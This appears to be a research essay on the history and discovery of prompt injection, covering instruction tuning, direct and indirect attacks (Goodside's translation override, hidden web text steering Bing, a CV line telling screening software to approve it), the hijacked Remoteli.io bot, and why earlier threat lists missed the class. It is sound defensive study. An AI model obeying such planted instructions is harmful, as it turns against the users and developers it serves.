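# Anticipating new classes of AI vulnerability when capabilities change: lessons from the late discovery of prompt injection

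## Instruction tuning, prompt injection and what makes a vulnerability class new

Prompt injection is a weakness in software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction, against the wishes of the developer or user. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the model instead follows an instruction hidden on the page. The weakness followed a change in what models could do. In 2021 and 2022 researchers trained them to carry out tasks described in plain language, and developers built products on that ability. The public first heard of prompt injection in September 2022.

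Such a change in what an AI system can do is a capability shift, and several more have followed. Models have gained tools, memories, control of computers and ways to message other models. Each shift may open weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet. Prompt injection is the natural case for testing whether people can find such weaknesses in advance by reasoning from the capability itself.

### What the model receives

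A language model takes in text as a sequence of short units called tokens and predicts the next token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts the separate turns shown in a chat window with the single continuous string the model receives. That string contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier output and any web page or file the software has fetched.

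Role tags are labels that mark each part of the string as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. They began as a workaround that people typed in themselves. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 might respond to a simple sum with another sum, because it only continued the text, so people added speaker labels to make the input look like a dialogue. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began to insert the labels automatically. The tags are a weak barrier. Ye and colleagues measured models' internal activity and found that it tracked how a passage sounded more closely than how it was tagged.

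### What instruction tuning changed

Before 2021, people usually got GPT-3 to do a task by showing it a few worked examples and letting it continue the pattern. Instruction tuning trains a model further so that it can carry out tasks described in plain language, without examples. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 datasets as plain requests and trained a Google model, FLAN, on them. When neither model was given examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, all from kinds of task left out of FLAN's training. Versions trained on the same data without the instructions did much worse.

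*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar model, T0, which matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unfamiliar datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI brought the method to its paying customers. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI трained the model further on both to produce InstructGPT. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions also generalized to computer code and sometimes to other languages, though its training data contained very few instructions of either kind.

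The format of the inputs matters as much as the scores. T0's trainers used templates, which are fixed wording with slots that software fills with items from a dataset. The sample customer prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' paper have the same format. One sets up a rewriting task and leaves a slot for the summary of a play. The request and the material are both ordinary language in a single string, so if the material contains a request of its own, the model has only context to distinguish it from the original request.

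Instruction tuning is not the whole cause, however. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) showed that an attacker can also redirect a model that works from examples alone, by slipping in examples of a different task. This makes it harder to date the arrival of the capability. Better instruction-following does seem to have made models more vulnerable. *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (Sandoval, 2026) reports tests from 2022 in which attacks on undefended GPT-3 models succeeded about 31% of the time. Attacks worked more often on the most capable GPT-3 model than on the smaller ones, and far more often than on the older GPT-2. Those models differ in size as well as in training, so I would not attribute the whole difference to instruction tuning.

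### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The problem became public on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked GPT-3 to translate a piece of English text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a taunt as the translation. GPT-3 returned the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack and explained that it mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a stranger typed. Within days a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot built that way, and users got it to post nonsense and reveal its instructions.

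In these direct cases the attacker types into the application and overrides the developer's wishes. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where a model will later read it, without ever touching the application. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. In this form the victim is an innocent user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

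### Flaws, variants and classes

A flaw is one mistake in one product. A vulnerability class is a family of weaknesses that share one underlying cause, and a variant is a new wording or route of attack that exploits a known cause. Two attacks belong to the same class if the same change to the system's design would stop both by removing their cause, while leaving the feature working. If the feature didn't have to keep working, all attacks would belong to one class, because switching the computer off stops them all.

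SQL injection, a much older weakness, illustrates the test. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by joining a fixed command to a name that the visitor types, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead and have the database run it. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 28,932 flaws of this kind. One design change deals with all of them. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) points to prepared statements, which the database system MySQL introduced in 2004. They keep the command separate from the visitor's data, so the database never treats the data as a command. Filtering out suspicious input stops only some variants.

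MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks SQL injection second, because developers keep writing software without the known fix.

Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, and Willison drew the parallel at once, hoping for a model that would accept instructions and data through separate inputs. One GPT-3 model already did, and attacks through its data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought such a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model designs. David C argues that a fix can work in a database because the database distinguishes commands from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour some text over other text makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't create that distinction. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether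 existing defences even teach models to tell the roles apart, since the models may only have memorised familiar attacks.

For prompt injection, the test has to assume a design that nobody has yet built, a model that reliably ignores instructions from unauthorised text. This limits the test, because people can disagree about what a hypothetical fix would cover, but it still sorts the main cases. Such a model would translate Goodside's sentence instead of obeying it, and would summarise the web page despite its planted instructions, so direct and indirect injection belong to the same class.

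### Jailbreaking and adversarial examples

Jailbreaking means getting a model past the safety limits its maker trained into it, often by wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional scene. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, only prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. The design test also separates the two. A jailbreaker is usually a user who is entitled to give instructions, so a model that checked authority perfectly would still need another defence against forbidden requests. Usage remains unsettled. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in a report, which Willison criticised for this in January 2024.

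An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Research on language had produced strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any text. These attacks make the model do its assigned task badly, whereas a prompt injection gives it a different task. Greshake and colleagues note that attacks on machine-learning models typically rely on powerful algorithms and optimisation, while prompt injection takes little expertise and almost no knowledge of the model. An authority check would not help against an adversarial example, because the altered text need not contain an instruction.

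### One new class or several?

Many people who work on the problem see the later attacks on agents, AI systems that take several steps towards a goal and act through tools, as prompt injection delivered by new routes. Sandoval treats today's agent attacks as a bigger version of the 2022 problem, because they can cause real actions and not just bad text. Willison describes the theft of private data from agents as one kind of prompt injection attack, and says that injection creates other, nastier risks too. On this view, prompt injection is the only new class of vulnerability since 2021, and later attacks have extended what it can affect.

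Sources count the classes differently. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, places it under command injection, a family that also covers attacks on older command languages. By that count, 2022 brought no new class. The same entry cautions that indirect injection may have a different root cause and belong under another heading, which would make prompt injection two classes. MITRE's own terms differ from the usage here. In its *Common Terms Cheatsheet*, a "class" is broader than an entry like this one, and a "variant" is a weakness tied to a particular technology. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on agents into eight classes.

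GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 19 recorded flaws in October 2026. That count does not settle the matter, because MITRE's label dates from November 2024 and MITRE's guidance assigns some cases to other labels.

The design test supports much of the one-class view. Hostile instructions in an email, a document or a tool's output all fail against a model that checks authority, and Truong-Le and colleagues also allow that these may be a single mechanism. They disagree with the one-class view where an attack depends on executable code. If an agent installs an add-on that contains a malicious program, a model that ignored every instruction in the add-on's text could still run the program, and the remedy is to check or confine the software. If "prompt injection" included such attacks, the term would no longer identify a cause.

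The definition of a new class also determines how many surprises there are to explain. If there has been only one class, researchers were surprised once, and since 2022 they have only had to ask where else outside text enters the model's input. If tools or memory introduced new causes, there were several surprises, each with its own discovery gap, the time between a capability's arrival and the first known report of the weakness it created. A broad definition also makes forecasts look better, because anyone who predicted "more prompt injection" in 2022 can claim to have foreseen nearly everything since.

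### Could someone have worked it out?

Prompt injection could arguably have been deduced from the capability alone, before anyone had seen an attack. By March 2022, published papers described models that carried out tasks stated in plain language, including kinds of task absent from their training. The same papers showed prompts with slots for inserted text, some of which would come from strangers, who could write requests of their own. Programmers had known for more than two decades that when a system mixes commands with a stranger's data, it can end up treating the data as commands.

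Hindsight makes each step of the argument look easier than it was. The argument does not establish which of two conflicting requests a model will follow, and the results were erratic. Of the six wordings Selvi tried against the translation prompt, four worked and the model translated the other two into French. A careful reader in early 2022 could have used the argument to suspect the weakness and design a simple experiment to check for it, but could hardly have predicted how often attacks would succeed. The suspicion would have been enough, because the weakness took only one sentence to demonstrate.

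## How long prompt injection went unnoticed

Prompt injection took between three and twenty months to come to light, depending on the dates chosen. The three-month figure runs from when OpenAI made instruction-following models the default on its paid service to when a small company says it privately reported the weakness. The twenty-month figure runs from OpenAI's first trials of such models to the article that made the attack's name widely known.

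### When the capability arrived

OpenAI's customers could use instruction-following models well before the company made them the default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, dated 27 January 2022, announced that InstructGPT was now the default on its API, the service through which developers' software sends text to a model. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) confirmed the change. But the announcement also says that the models had been in beta for more than a year, and a footnote dates an earlier version to January 2021. Press coverage is consistent with this timeline. SiliconANGLE (2021) listed the "Instruct series" among the service's main improvements in November 2021, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text generating models that it claims are less toxic* described a pilot with selected customers that year.

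Two research papers offer other starting points. Wei and colleagues posted their paper on Google's FLAN on 3 September 2021, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper on T0, followed on 15 October. Google published code for loading FLAN's training data, so outsiders could study the method but not query the model. The T0 team put its trained models online, where anyone with suitable hardware could try conflicting instructions on them.

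The period in which prompt injection went unnoticed arguably began even earlier. In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) argue that a model must be able to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can hijack it, since a system that can only translate would translate the attack. Their measurements from 2022 fit this loosely. Attempts to replace the model's task succeeded 26%, 31%, 18% and 24% of the time on four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, which doesn't support the paper's remark that the largest was about four times as vulnerable as the smallest. The highest rate, 46%, came from OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. That result is weak evidence, because they scored attacks by how closely the output matched a target text, which can't always distinguish following an instruction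 from repeating it. If the result holds, the weakness may have been discoverable in GPT-3 from 2020.

### The first reports

The earliest known report of prompt injection was private. Preamble, a start-up that sells security for AI systems, says it discovered the weakness on 3 May 2022 and emailed OpenAI the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged the message within 30 minutes. Preamble says it then sent more examples on 4 May and possible defences on 19 May.

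Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, later described the discovery in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026). The company's early tests had focused on whether models would leak their training data, because it wanted to protect customers' personal information. In early May 2022 the team found that simply asking a model to ignore its earlier instructions could override them. One such request got GPT-3 to mislabel a sentence about a banana. McHugh called the weakness "command injection", after the older attacks on software. The company thought the method too simple and effective to publish, so it wrote a white paper and applied for patents on defences.

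Ten days after the private report, a Twitter user posting as @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and called it a prompt-injection attack. Willison now credits that post with coining the term, four months before the article that popularised it. The user reported no test, so it is doubtful whether the post counts as a discovery, but it is the nearest thing in the public record to someone working out the weakness in advance. The user started from a known attack on databases and the way developers were wrapping GPT-3, and suggested that an attacker might get the model to repeat the developer's instructions, which people did to a live product in September.

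*Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues), published on 5 September 2022, tested 40 handwritten prompts that told a model to discard its classification task and give a wrong label. Hezekiah Branch of Tufts University designed and ran the experiments, and seven co-authors at Preamble supplied the idea. In the paper's GPT-3 example, the model rated the planted label more likely than the correct one by nearly 14%. The attack also worked 42.5% of the time on BERT and 67.5% of the time on each of two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

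Those three results are harder to interpret. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words and aren't trained to carry out requests, so the planted label may have changed their output just by being in the text. Branch and colleagues treated the whole problem as one of adversarial examples and described the models they tested as having no fine-tuning. In 2026, McHugh gave nearly the opposite explanation, that training models to obey instructions made the attack possible. Someone who read the paper in September 2022 would have learned that GPT-3 had a serious security problem, but not that the problem came from its most useful new ability, following instructions.

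Goodside's translation example, six days later, was the demonstration that caught on. The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022) identifies Goodside as a data scientist at Copy.ai. Willison, a programmer who had been using GPT-3 to turn ordinary questions into database queries, dates the posts to 11 September. An archived copy of one is dated 12 September, probably because of time zones. None of the finders whose employers are known worked at a laboratory that had trained the models.

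### The gap in days

The table shows the number of days from each possible start to each possible end. OpenAI gives only the month of its first deployment, so the top row contains ranges. Counting to Goodside's posts instead would make each figure in the last column one day smaller.

| Start | Private report, 3 May 2022 | Term used on Twitter, 13 May 2022 | Tests published, 5 September 2022 | Article explaining the attack, 12 September 2022 |
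|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early version, January 2021 | 457–487 | 467–497 | 582–612 | 589–619 |
| FLAN paper, 3 September 2021 | 242 | 252 | 367 | 374 |
| T0 paper, 15 October 2021 | 200 | 210 | 325 | 332 |
| InstructGPT as default, 27 January 2022 | 96 | 106 | 221 | 228 |

The top left figure, 15 to 16 months, comes closest to the discovery gap. It assumes that the January 2021 version already followed instructions well enough for the attack to work. OpenAI's announcement compares later models with GPT-3 and does not establish whether the January version did. Readers who reject the assumption can use T0, which outsiders could test for themselves, and get 200 days.

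The 96-day figure is narrower because it starts with a change to a default setting, and some customers had already been using such models for a year by then. The 374-day figure has a different fault, because it starts with a paper about a Google model that outsiders could not test and ends with an article about OpenAI's. The 228-day figure may matter most for developers, because they could build on the new default for that long before anyone publicly explained the problem with joining their instructions to a stranger's text.

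About four months of that time passed after Preamble's report, while at least two companies knew of the problem and most developers did not.

### The Twitter bot and Preamble's disclosure

Twitter users almost at once tried the technique on a bot run by Remoteli.io, a recruitment start-up that collects listings for remote jobs. The bot was meant to reply to people with cheerful remarks about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that on 15 September 2022 a few users found they could redirect the bot, and hundreds more joined in before it shut down. One of its replies was a mock threat against the US president. The Decoder noted that some of its posts spread false news or broke Twitter's rules. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the episode as *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked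 Using Prompt Injection Attacks*.

There was little damage beyond embarrassment. Willison told Ars Technica that an attack probably did not matter if only the person who typed the input saw the output. The bot was different because it published its replies under the company's name. Willison also expected nearly every other bot built on GPT-3 to be vulnerable.

Journalists disagreed about who discovered prompt injection. Ars Technica credited Preamble's paper with the discovery and Goodside with bringing it to wide attention. The Register and The Decoder credited Goodside. Preamble says it released its private report on 22 September. The next day one of its researchers, Jonathan Rodriguez Cefalu, claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). Rodriguez Cefalu said the company was releasing the report because of the month's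 publicity and because people had now used the attack on a live system.

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, had written that he "had not previously considered" the attack. Readers of the blog recognised the pattern immediately. One compared it to macros in Microsoft Word, small programs that can hide inside a document. Another traced the underlying difficulty, that computers have no natural boundary between instructions and data, to the late 1960s. These readers had already been shown the attack, so their comparisons are weak evidence that they would have predicted it.

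### How much the record can establish

Preamble has a commercial interest in being credited as the first to discover prompt injection. It advertises the discovery to potential customers alongside its patents on defences, and a later company paper, *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), repeats both claims. The paper also presents the 2022 experiments as work on separating instructions from users' content, whereas the original write-up described them in terms of adversarial examples.

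Some evidence for the claim predates the publicity. Branch and colleagues mentioned a report to OpenAI in the paper they posted on 5 September, six days before Goodside's examples, so Preamble did not invent the report afterwards to share in the attention. The paper does not date the report, however, so the evidence for the exact day comes from emails that Preamble later published. Without the claim, the gap grows by only ten days if @himbodhisattva's question counts as a report, or by 125 days if a published test is required.

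These are the dates of first reports, and somebody may have known earlier. A developer whose translation tool followed an instruction in the text it was meant to translate could have taken this for an ordinary mistake, fixed the prompt and told nobody. OpenAI's staff might have seen the behaviour during the year of beta testing. Someone who noticed it but saw no security problem would not quite have discovered prompt injection, since discovering it partly meant realising that the text could come from someone hostile. The figures in the table are best read as upper limits on how long the behaviour went unseen.

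### Late or quick?

Prompt injection was arguably discovered late, because finding it took so little skill. Four days after the attack got a widely known name, Willison remarked that anyone who could write a sentence in any human language was a potential attacker or vulnerability researcher. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early systematic study, found that people with little skill could redirect GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs, and described research on malicious users as scarce.

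OpenAI had also come close to the idea. The January 2022 announcement warned that training models to follow users' instructions might make them easier to misuse if someone asked for unsafe output. McHugh reads this as a forecast of prompt injection, which seems generous. The warning concerned a user who asks for something harmful, which is closer to jailbreaking. OpenAI's proposed remedy was to teach models to refuse certain requests, which would not stop a model from following an outsider's harmless but unwanted instruction, such as a request for a different translation.

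Those who think the discovery was quick can point out that there was little to attack. OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 and reviewed applications before they went live. Models had no tools, memory or internet connection, so in McHugh's account an attacker could do little more than obtain forbidden text or cause a wrong classification. Someone typing into a private test page gained nothing by overriding their own instructions. On this view, discovery had to wait for products that put a stranger's text into a developer's prompt and gave the stranger something to gain.

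The timing of the reports gives this some support. No known report dates from 2021, but Preamble, @himbodhisattva and Goodside all arrived at the idea within just over four months of one another. If they did so independently, which the record does not prove, wider use probably mattered more than the existence of the capability. The Twitter bot is weaker evidence than it seems, because the users who quickly hijacked it had Goodside's examples to copy.

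Anticipating a weakness means finding it before products expose people to it, and by that standard the discovery was still late. The delay should be counted from when the capability became available for testing, which was probably January 2021, going by OpenAI's own dates. Few people had a reason to look because there were few products, but a researcher who wondered what else an instruction-following model might obey could have tested this with only the model.

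## What researchers were looking for in 2021, and what they missed

Several groups published long lists of threats to large models in the second half of 2021, as researchers were starting to use instruction tuning. Most of the threats were real, but the groups usually thought of an attack as a way to get a wrong answer to a fixed task. That made it harder to anticipate attacks that give the model a different task.

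### The threat lists

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, sorted the problems by the three traditional aims of computer security. Six concern confidentiality, such as working out whether a person's data was in the training set, recovering training examples, or stealing the model's parameters. One concerns availability, which an attacker can reduce with inputs or training data that waste computing time. In the three that concern integrity, an attacker corrupts the training data (poisoning), alters what the finished model receives (evasion), or does both, so that a hidden signal sets off a planted behaviour (a backdoor).

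Researchers in 2021 defined evasion as any change to an input that produces the output an attacker wants, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. But they described how it works much more narrowly, as an attacker making a small change that people cannot perceive and that causes a classifier to pick the wrong label.

This narrower focus follows from how Jia and colleagues pictured the model. They used "foundation model", a large model that others adapt to many uses, interchangeably with "encoder", a model that turns an input into a list of numbers called features. A developer then trains a small classifier on those features or retrains the whole model for one job. Either way, the task is stored in trained parameters, which a stranger's text can't change. A developer using GPT-3 could instead write the task into the prompt, next to the stranger's text. Jia and colleagues mentioned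 GPT in their opening line, but their main example of a language model was BERT, which developers retrain for each task.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a book-length report from Stanford, came out in August 2021. In its security section, Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li compared a foundation model to an operating system, since a weakness in either can spread to every application built on it. They warned about poisoned web data, memorised private information, and short strings that could make GPT-2 produce predefined text.

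They also described an attack that used ordinary words. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that a driverless car might mistake the word "green" on a billboard for a green light. In both cases, a stranger's words mislead the system about what is in front of it but don't change its task.

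The section mentioned adversarial reprogramming, an attack that replaces a model's task, but put it under "function creep", the use of a model for purposes its makers didn't foresee. The main example was facial recognition with CLIP, which OpenAI had declared out of scope. That is misuse by someone who already has the model, and it doesn't cover a stranger redirecting someone else's product.

The missing facts were in other sections of the report, within about twenty pages. The theory section explained that GPT-3 receives worked examples and a new item joined in one prompt. The section on interpretability, the study of how models produce their behaviour, described getting GPT-3 to judge a film review by adding a few words after it, which put the task and a stranger's writing in the same string. The security section was later revised and now cites papers from 2022, but its list of risks still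 does not connect these facts.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, November 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark that applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether two questions ask the same thing. The attacks included typos, synonyms, paraphrases and irrelevant additions such as random web addresses. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the original text correctly but mislabelled the altered version.

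Most of the effort went into making sure the attacks would not fool people too. Wang and colleagues discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and had five people check each surviving machine-made example. Around 90% of the machine-made examples failed the checks. The rest were still damaging. ELECTRA, a leading model, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tests but 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

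No added text could have made AdvGLUE show that an input can switch a model to a different task, because the benchmark scored models only on a few permitted labels. If an added sentence had asked for a poem, it could at most have changed the label, and the benchmark would have recorded an ordinary mistake.

The broadest list came from DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which explicitly aimed to anticipate risks and marked each of the 21 it listed as observed or anticipated. Its malicious use category covers users and developers who want to cause harm, so the attacker is the person giving the model its instructions. In one example, a censor asks a model to flag criticism of the government in text written by other people, who would have good reason to influence the result. The paper discusses how the censor could harm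 these writers, but doesn't consider that they could use their text to manipulate the model.

They also left out risks that depend on specific applications, which would exclude much of prompt injection. They did predict that they would miss some risks that only become visible over time.

### Sentences added to a passage

Some earlier experiments came much closer to prompt injection than the lists did. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The attacker could add one sentence to the end of the paragraph but could not change the question.

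The researchers wrote each added sentence by altering key words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. If the question was where Tesla moved in 1880, the added sentence might mention somebody else moving to Chicago in 1881. Across sixteen models, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. One version of the attack chose an approved sentence at random, without querying the model, and still cut the score of one strong system from 80.0 to 46.9. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

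This closely resembles indirect prompt injection, since a stranger makes the model fail by adding a sentence to a document. But Jia and Liang counted an attack as successful when it made the model's answer to the original question worse. They were testing whether models could distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares its words, so their method produced only statements. Their rules would also have allowed requests, which need not contradict the correct answer or confuse a human reader.

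In 2017 there was no point in testing an inserted instruction, because the models could only select a stretch of text from the paragraph and had no way to carry out a new task. The assumption that the task was fixed was correct for those models but became wrong later, when models could write freely and follow requests. The original finding remained true, so nobody had to revisit the experiment to correct it.

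### Universal adversarial triggers

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that would push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. Their program started with a repeated filler word and repeatedly picked better replacements over many examples, using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter the output. A three-word trigger reduced one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

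For question-answering models, Wallace and colleagues placed a chosen answer inside the trigger. One model returned exactly that answer to 44% to 48% of questions asking who, when or where. They explained that an attacker could do this by altering a web page that a search engine or home assistant would read. This is the route indirect prompt injection takes, and they described it more than three years before Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on Bing.

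When attacking the review classifier, the researchers banned words that express an opinion, because adding "amazing" to a negative review would be too obvious a trick. This made sense for a study of hidden flaws in models, but it also ruled out text that affects a model through its meaning, such as an injected instruction.

The other decision concerned GPT-2, which writes free text. They considered it impossible to force one specific output regardless of the input, because a strong language model continues whatever the user has written, so they aimed for racist text in general. Of 100 samples, 63 were explicitly racist. Instruction tuning removed the obstacle to forcing a specific output, since anyone can ask an instruction-following model for particular words, as Goodside did in his 2022 translation example.

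By 2021 the standard complaint about triggers was that they looked odd. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) objected that the strings were meaningless, so people could easily detect them. Wallace and colleagues had already suggested looking for grammatical triggers, partly to make them stealthier. That would have led researchers towards readable sentences, but as a way to disguise the attack rather than to give the model instructions.

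### Adversarial reprogramming

Researchers had already shown that an attacker could replace a model's task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them count squares. They put a small picture of the squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a specially computed pattern. Beforehand, they assigned the numbers one to ten to the first ten categories, so "white shark" meant three. The six models they attacked counted correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time.

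In their notation, *f* is the original model and *g* is the attacker's task. One function, *h_f*, puts the attacker's input *x* inside the pattern, and another, *h_g*, translates the model's label back into an answer. The attack works if

*h_g*(*f*(*h_f*(*x*))) = *g*(*x*).

Elsayed and colleagues also explained why this differs from pushing a model towards one wrong answer. A linear model multiplies each part of its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its score for data *x* and an attacker's pattern *θ* would be *v_x*·*x* + *v_θ*·*θ*. The pattern would add the same amount whatever the data were, so it could favour one answer but could not change how the model processed the data. To replace the task, one part of the input has to change how the model treats another part. Instruction tuning trains a model to let ordinary sentences change how it treats the rest of its input.

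The paper urged researchers to anticipate other goals attackers might have, and warned that someone might turn AI assistants into "spies or spam bots". *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to text by learning to swap the words of a new task for words the target model knew. One version needed only the labels the model returned. Neekhara and colleagues explicitly stated the fixed-task assumption, noting that ordinary adversarial examples leave the result "still limited to the original task".

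These researchers had noticed the assumption and abandoned it, but they missed prompt injection because of how they pictured the attacker. Their attacker had to compute a pattern or a word-swapping scheme, using the model's parameters or a large number of queries. The attacker also supplied the whole input and decoded the output, like a customer getting free computing from a service, so Elsayed and colleagues listed stolen computing power and broken usage rules as the main harms. In June 2022, a month after Preamble's private report, *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still defined the attack as finding the two mappings.

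Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) came very close to prompt injection while working on something else. In *WARP*, they used reprogramming as a helpful technique, training a few extra vectors and placing them around a sentence so that an unchanged language model would perform a chosen task. The method trained at most 25,000 numbers per task and scored 81.6 on the standard GLUE tests, higher than every listed system that trained fewer than 25 million.

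Hambardzumyan and colleagues thought adversarial reprogramming made more sense for language than for images, because language models offer "a shared space for both program and data". That phrase would probably have worried a software security specialist, since SQL injection also depends on mixing program and data. But in their experiments, mixing the two was simply convenient, because the same people controlled both.

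### How much the fixed-task assumption explains

The assumption fits AdvGLUE, the added sentences and the triggers, because in each the attacker could not change the task and succeeded by causing a wrong answer or one the attacker had chosen. A researcher using that definition of success could have seen a model obey an injected instruction and recorded it as another error, as Branch and colleagues nearly did in 2022.

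In 2021, researchers knew that an attacker could replace a model's task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report from that year, listed this attack, known as reprogramming. Researchers also knew that a stranger could alter a page that a model would read, but they treated the two as separate problems with different attackers. To connect them, researchers also had to notice that plain language could now set a model's task.

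Defining an error was also difficult. If a passage contains a request, whether the model should obey depends on who wrote the passage and what authority they have. The AdvGLUE checkers could agree on the right label for a sentence, but the data didn't show whose requests the model should follow. Without that information, a model that follows a request in its input has not clearly made a mistake.

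The near misses look more obvious in hindsight than they were. These papers stand out from a large literature only because we now know the outcome, and a reader in 2021 could have drawn quite different forecasts from them. The attention to poisoning was also reasonable. Tramèr and colleagues cited an attack on models like CLIP that altered only two of three million training examples. Timing is another excuse, since Weidinger and colleagues finished their work in the summer of 2021 and the Stanford report appeared in August, both before Google's FLAN paper in September. But GPT-3 already took its tasks from the prompt, as the Stanford report explained.

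Preamble's team found prompt injection even though it had started by looking for leaks of training data, one of the standard confidentiality problems. A tester looking for a different threat could still find the weakness by typing ordinary requests into a model.

Researchers kept using the older categories after prompt injection became public. *Foundation models in brief* (December 2022) repeated the Stanford warnings about single points of failure, poisoning and function creep. The security discussion in *A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models* (February 2023) covered adversarial samples, triggers, backdoors and privacy. Surveys take months to write, so neither is strong evidence that researchers resisted the new idea. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes adversarial attacks as adding imperceptible noise, and puts prompt injection under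 "Other Attacks".

### The experiment that was available

In late 2021, a researcher could have tested for the weakness by replacing the misleading statement in Jia and Liang's experiment with a harmless request, then giving the passage and question to an instruction-following model such as T0, which researchers could use without OpenAI's permission. Jia and Liang had released their data, and the random-sentence version of their experiment required no access to the model's workings.

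The researcher would also have had to change the scoring, because the usual score would have shown only that the answer got worse, which Jia and Liang had already found by adding statements. The researcher would have had to count how often the model followed the added instruction, and compare that with how often it gave the same response when the passage contained an irrelevant statement of similar length instead.

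No one can be sure what the experiment would have found. The 2022 tests that Selvi and Sandoval reported suggest that GPT-3 would sometimes have obeyed. T0 might have behaved differently, because its training included many questions about passages, which might have taught it to treat a passage only as material. If T0 had not obeyed, the result could have given false reassurance about OpenAI's models.

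Whether researchers had reason to run it depended on their field. A researcher in language processing might have found the result trivial, since a model trained to follow requests would have followed one. Wallace and colleagues had excluded obvious words for much the same reason, and the field placed more value on attacks that people could not notice. The Stanford report did encourage outsiders to probe models with handwritten prompts, but mainly to discover what the models could do.

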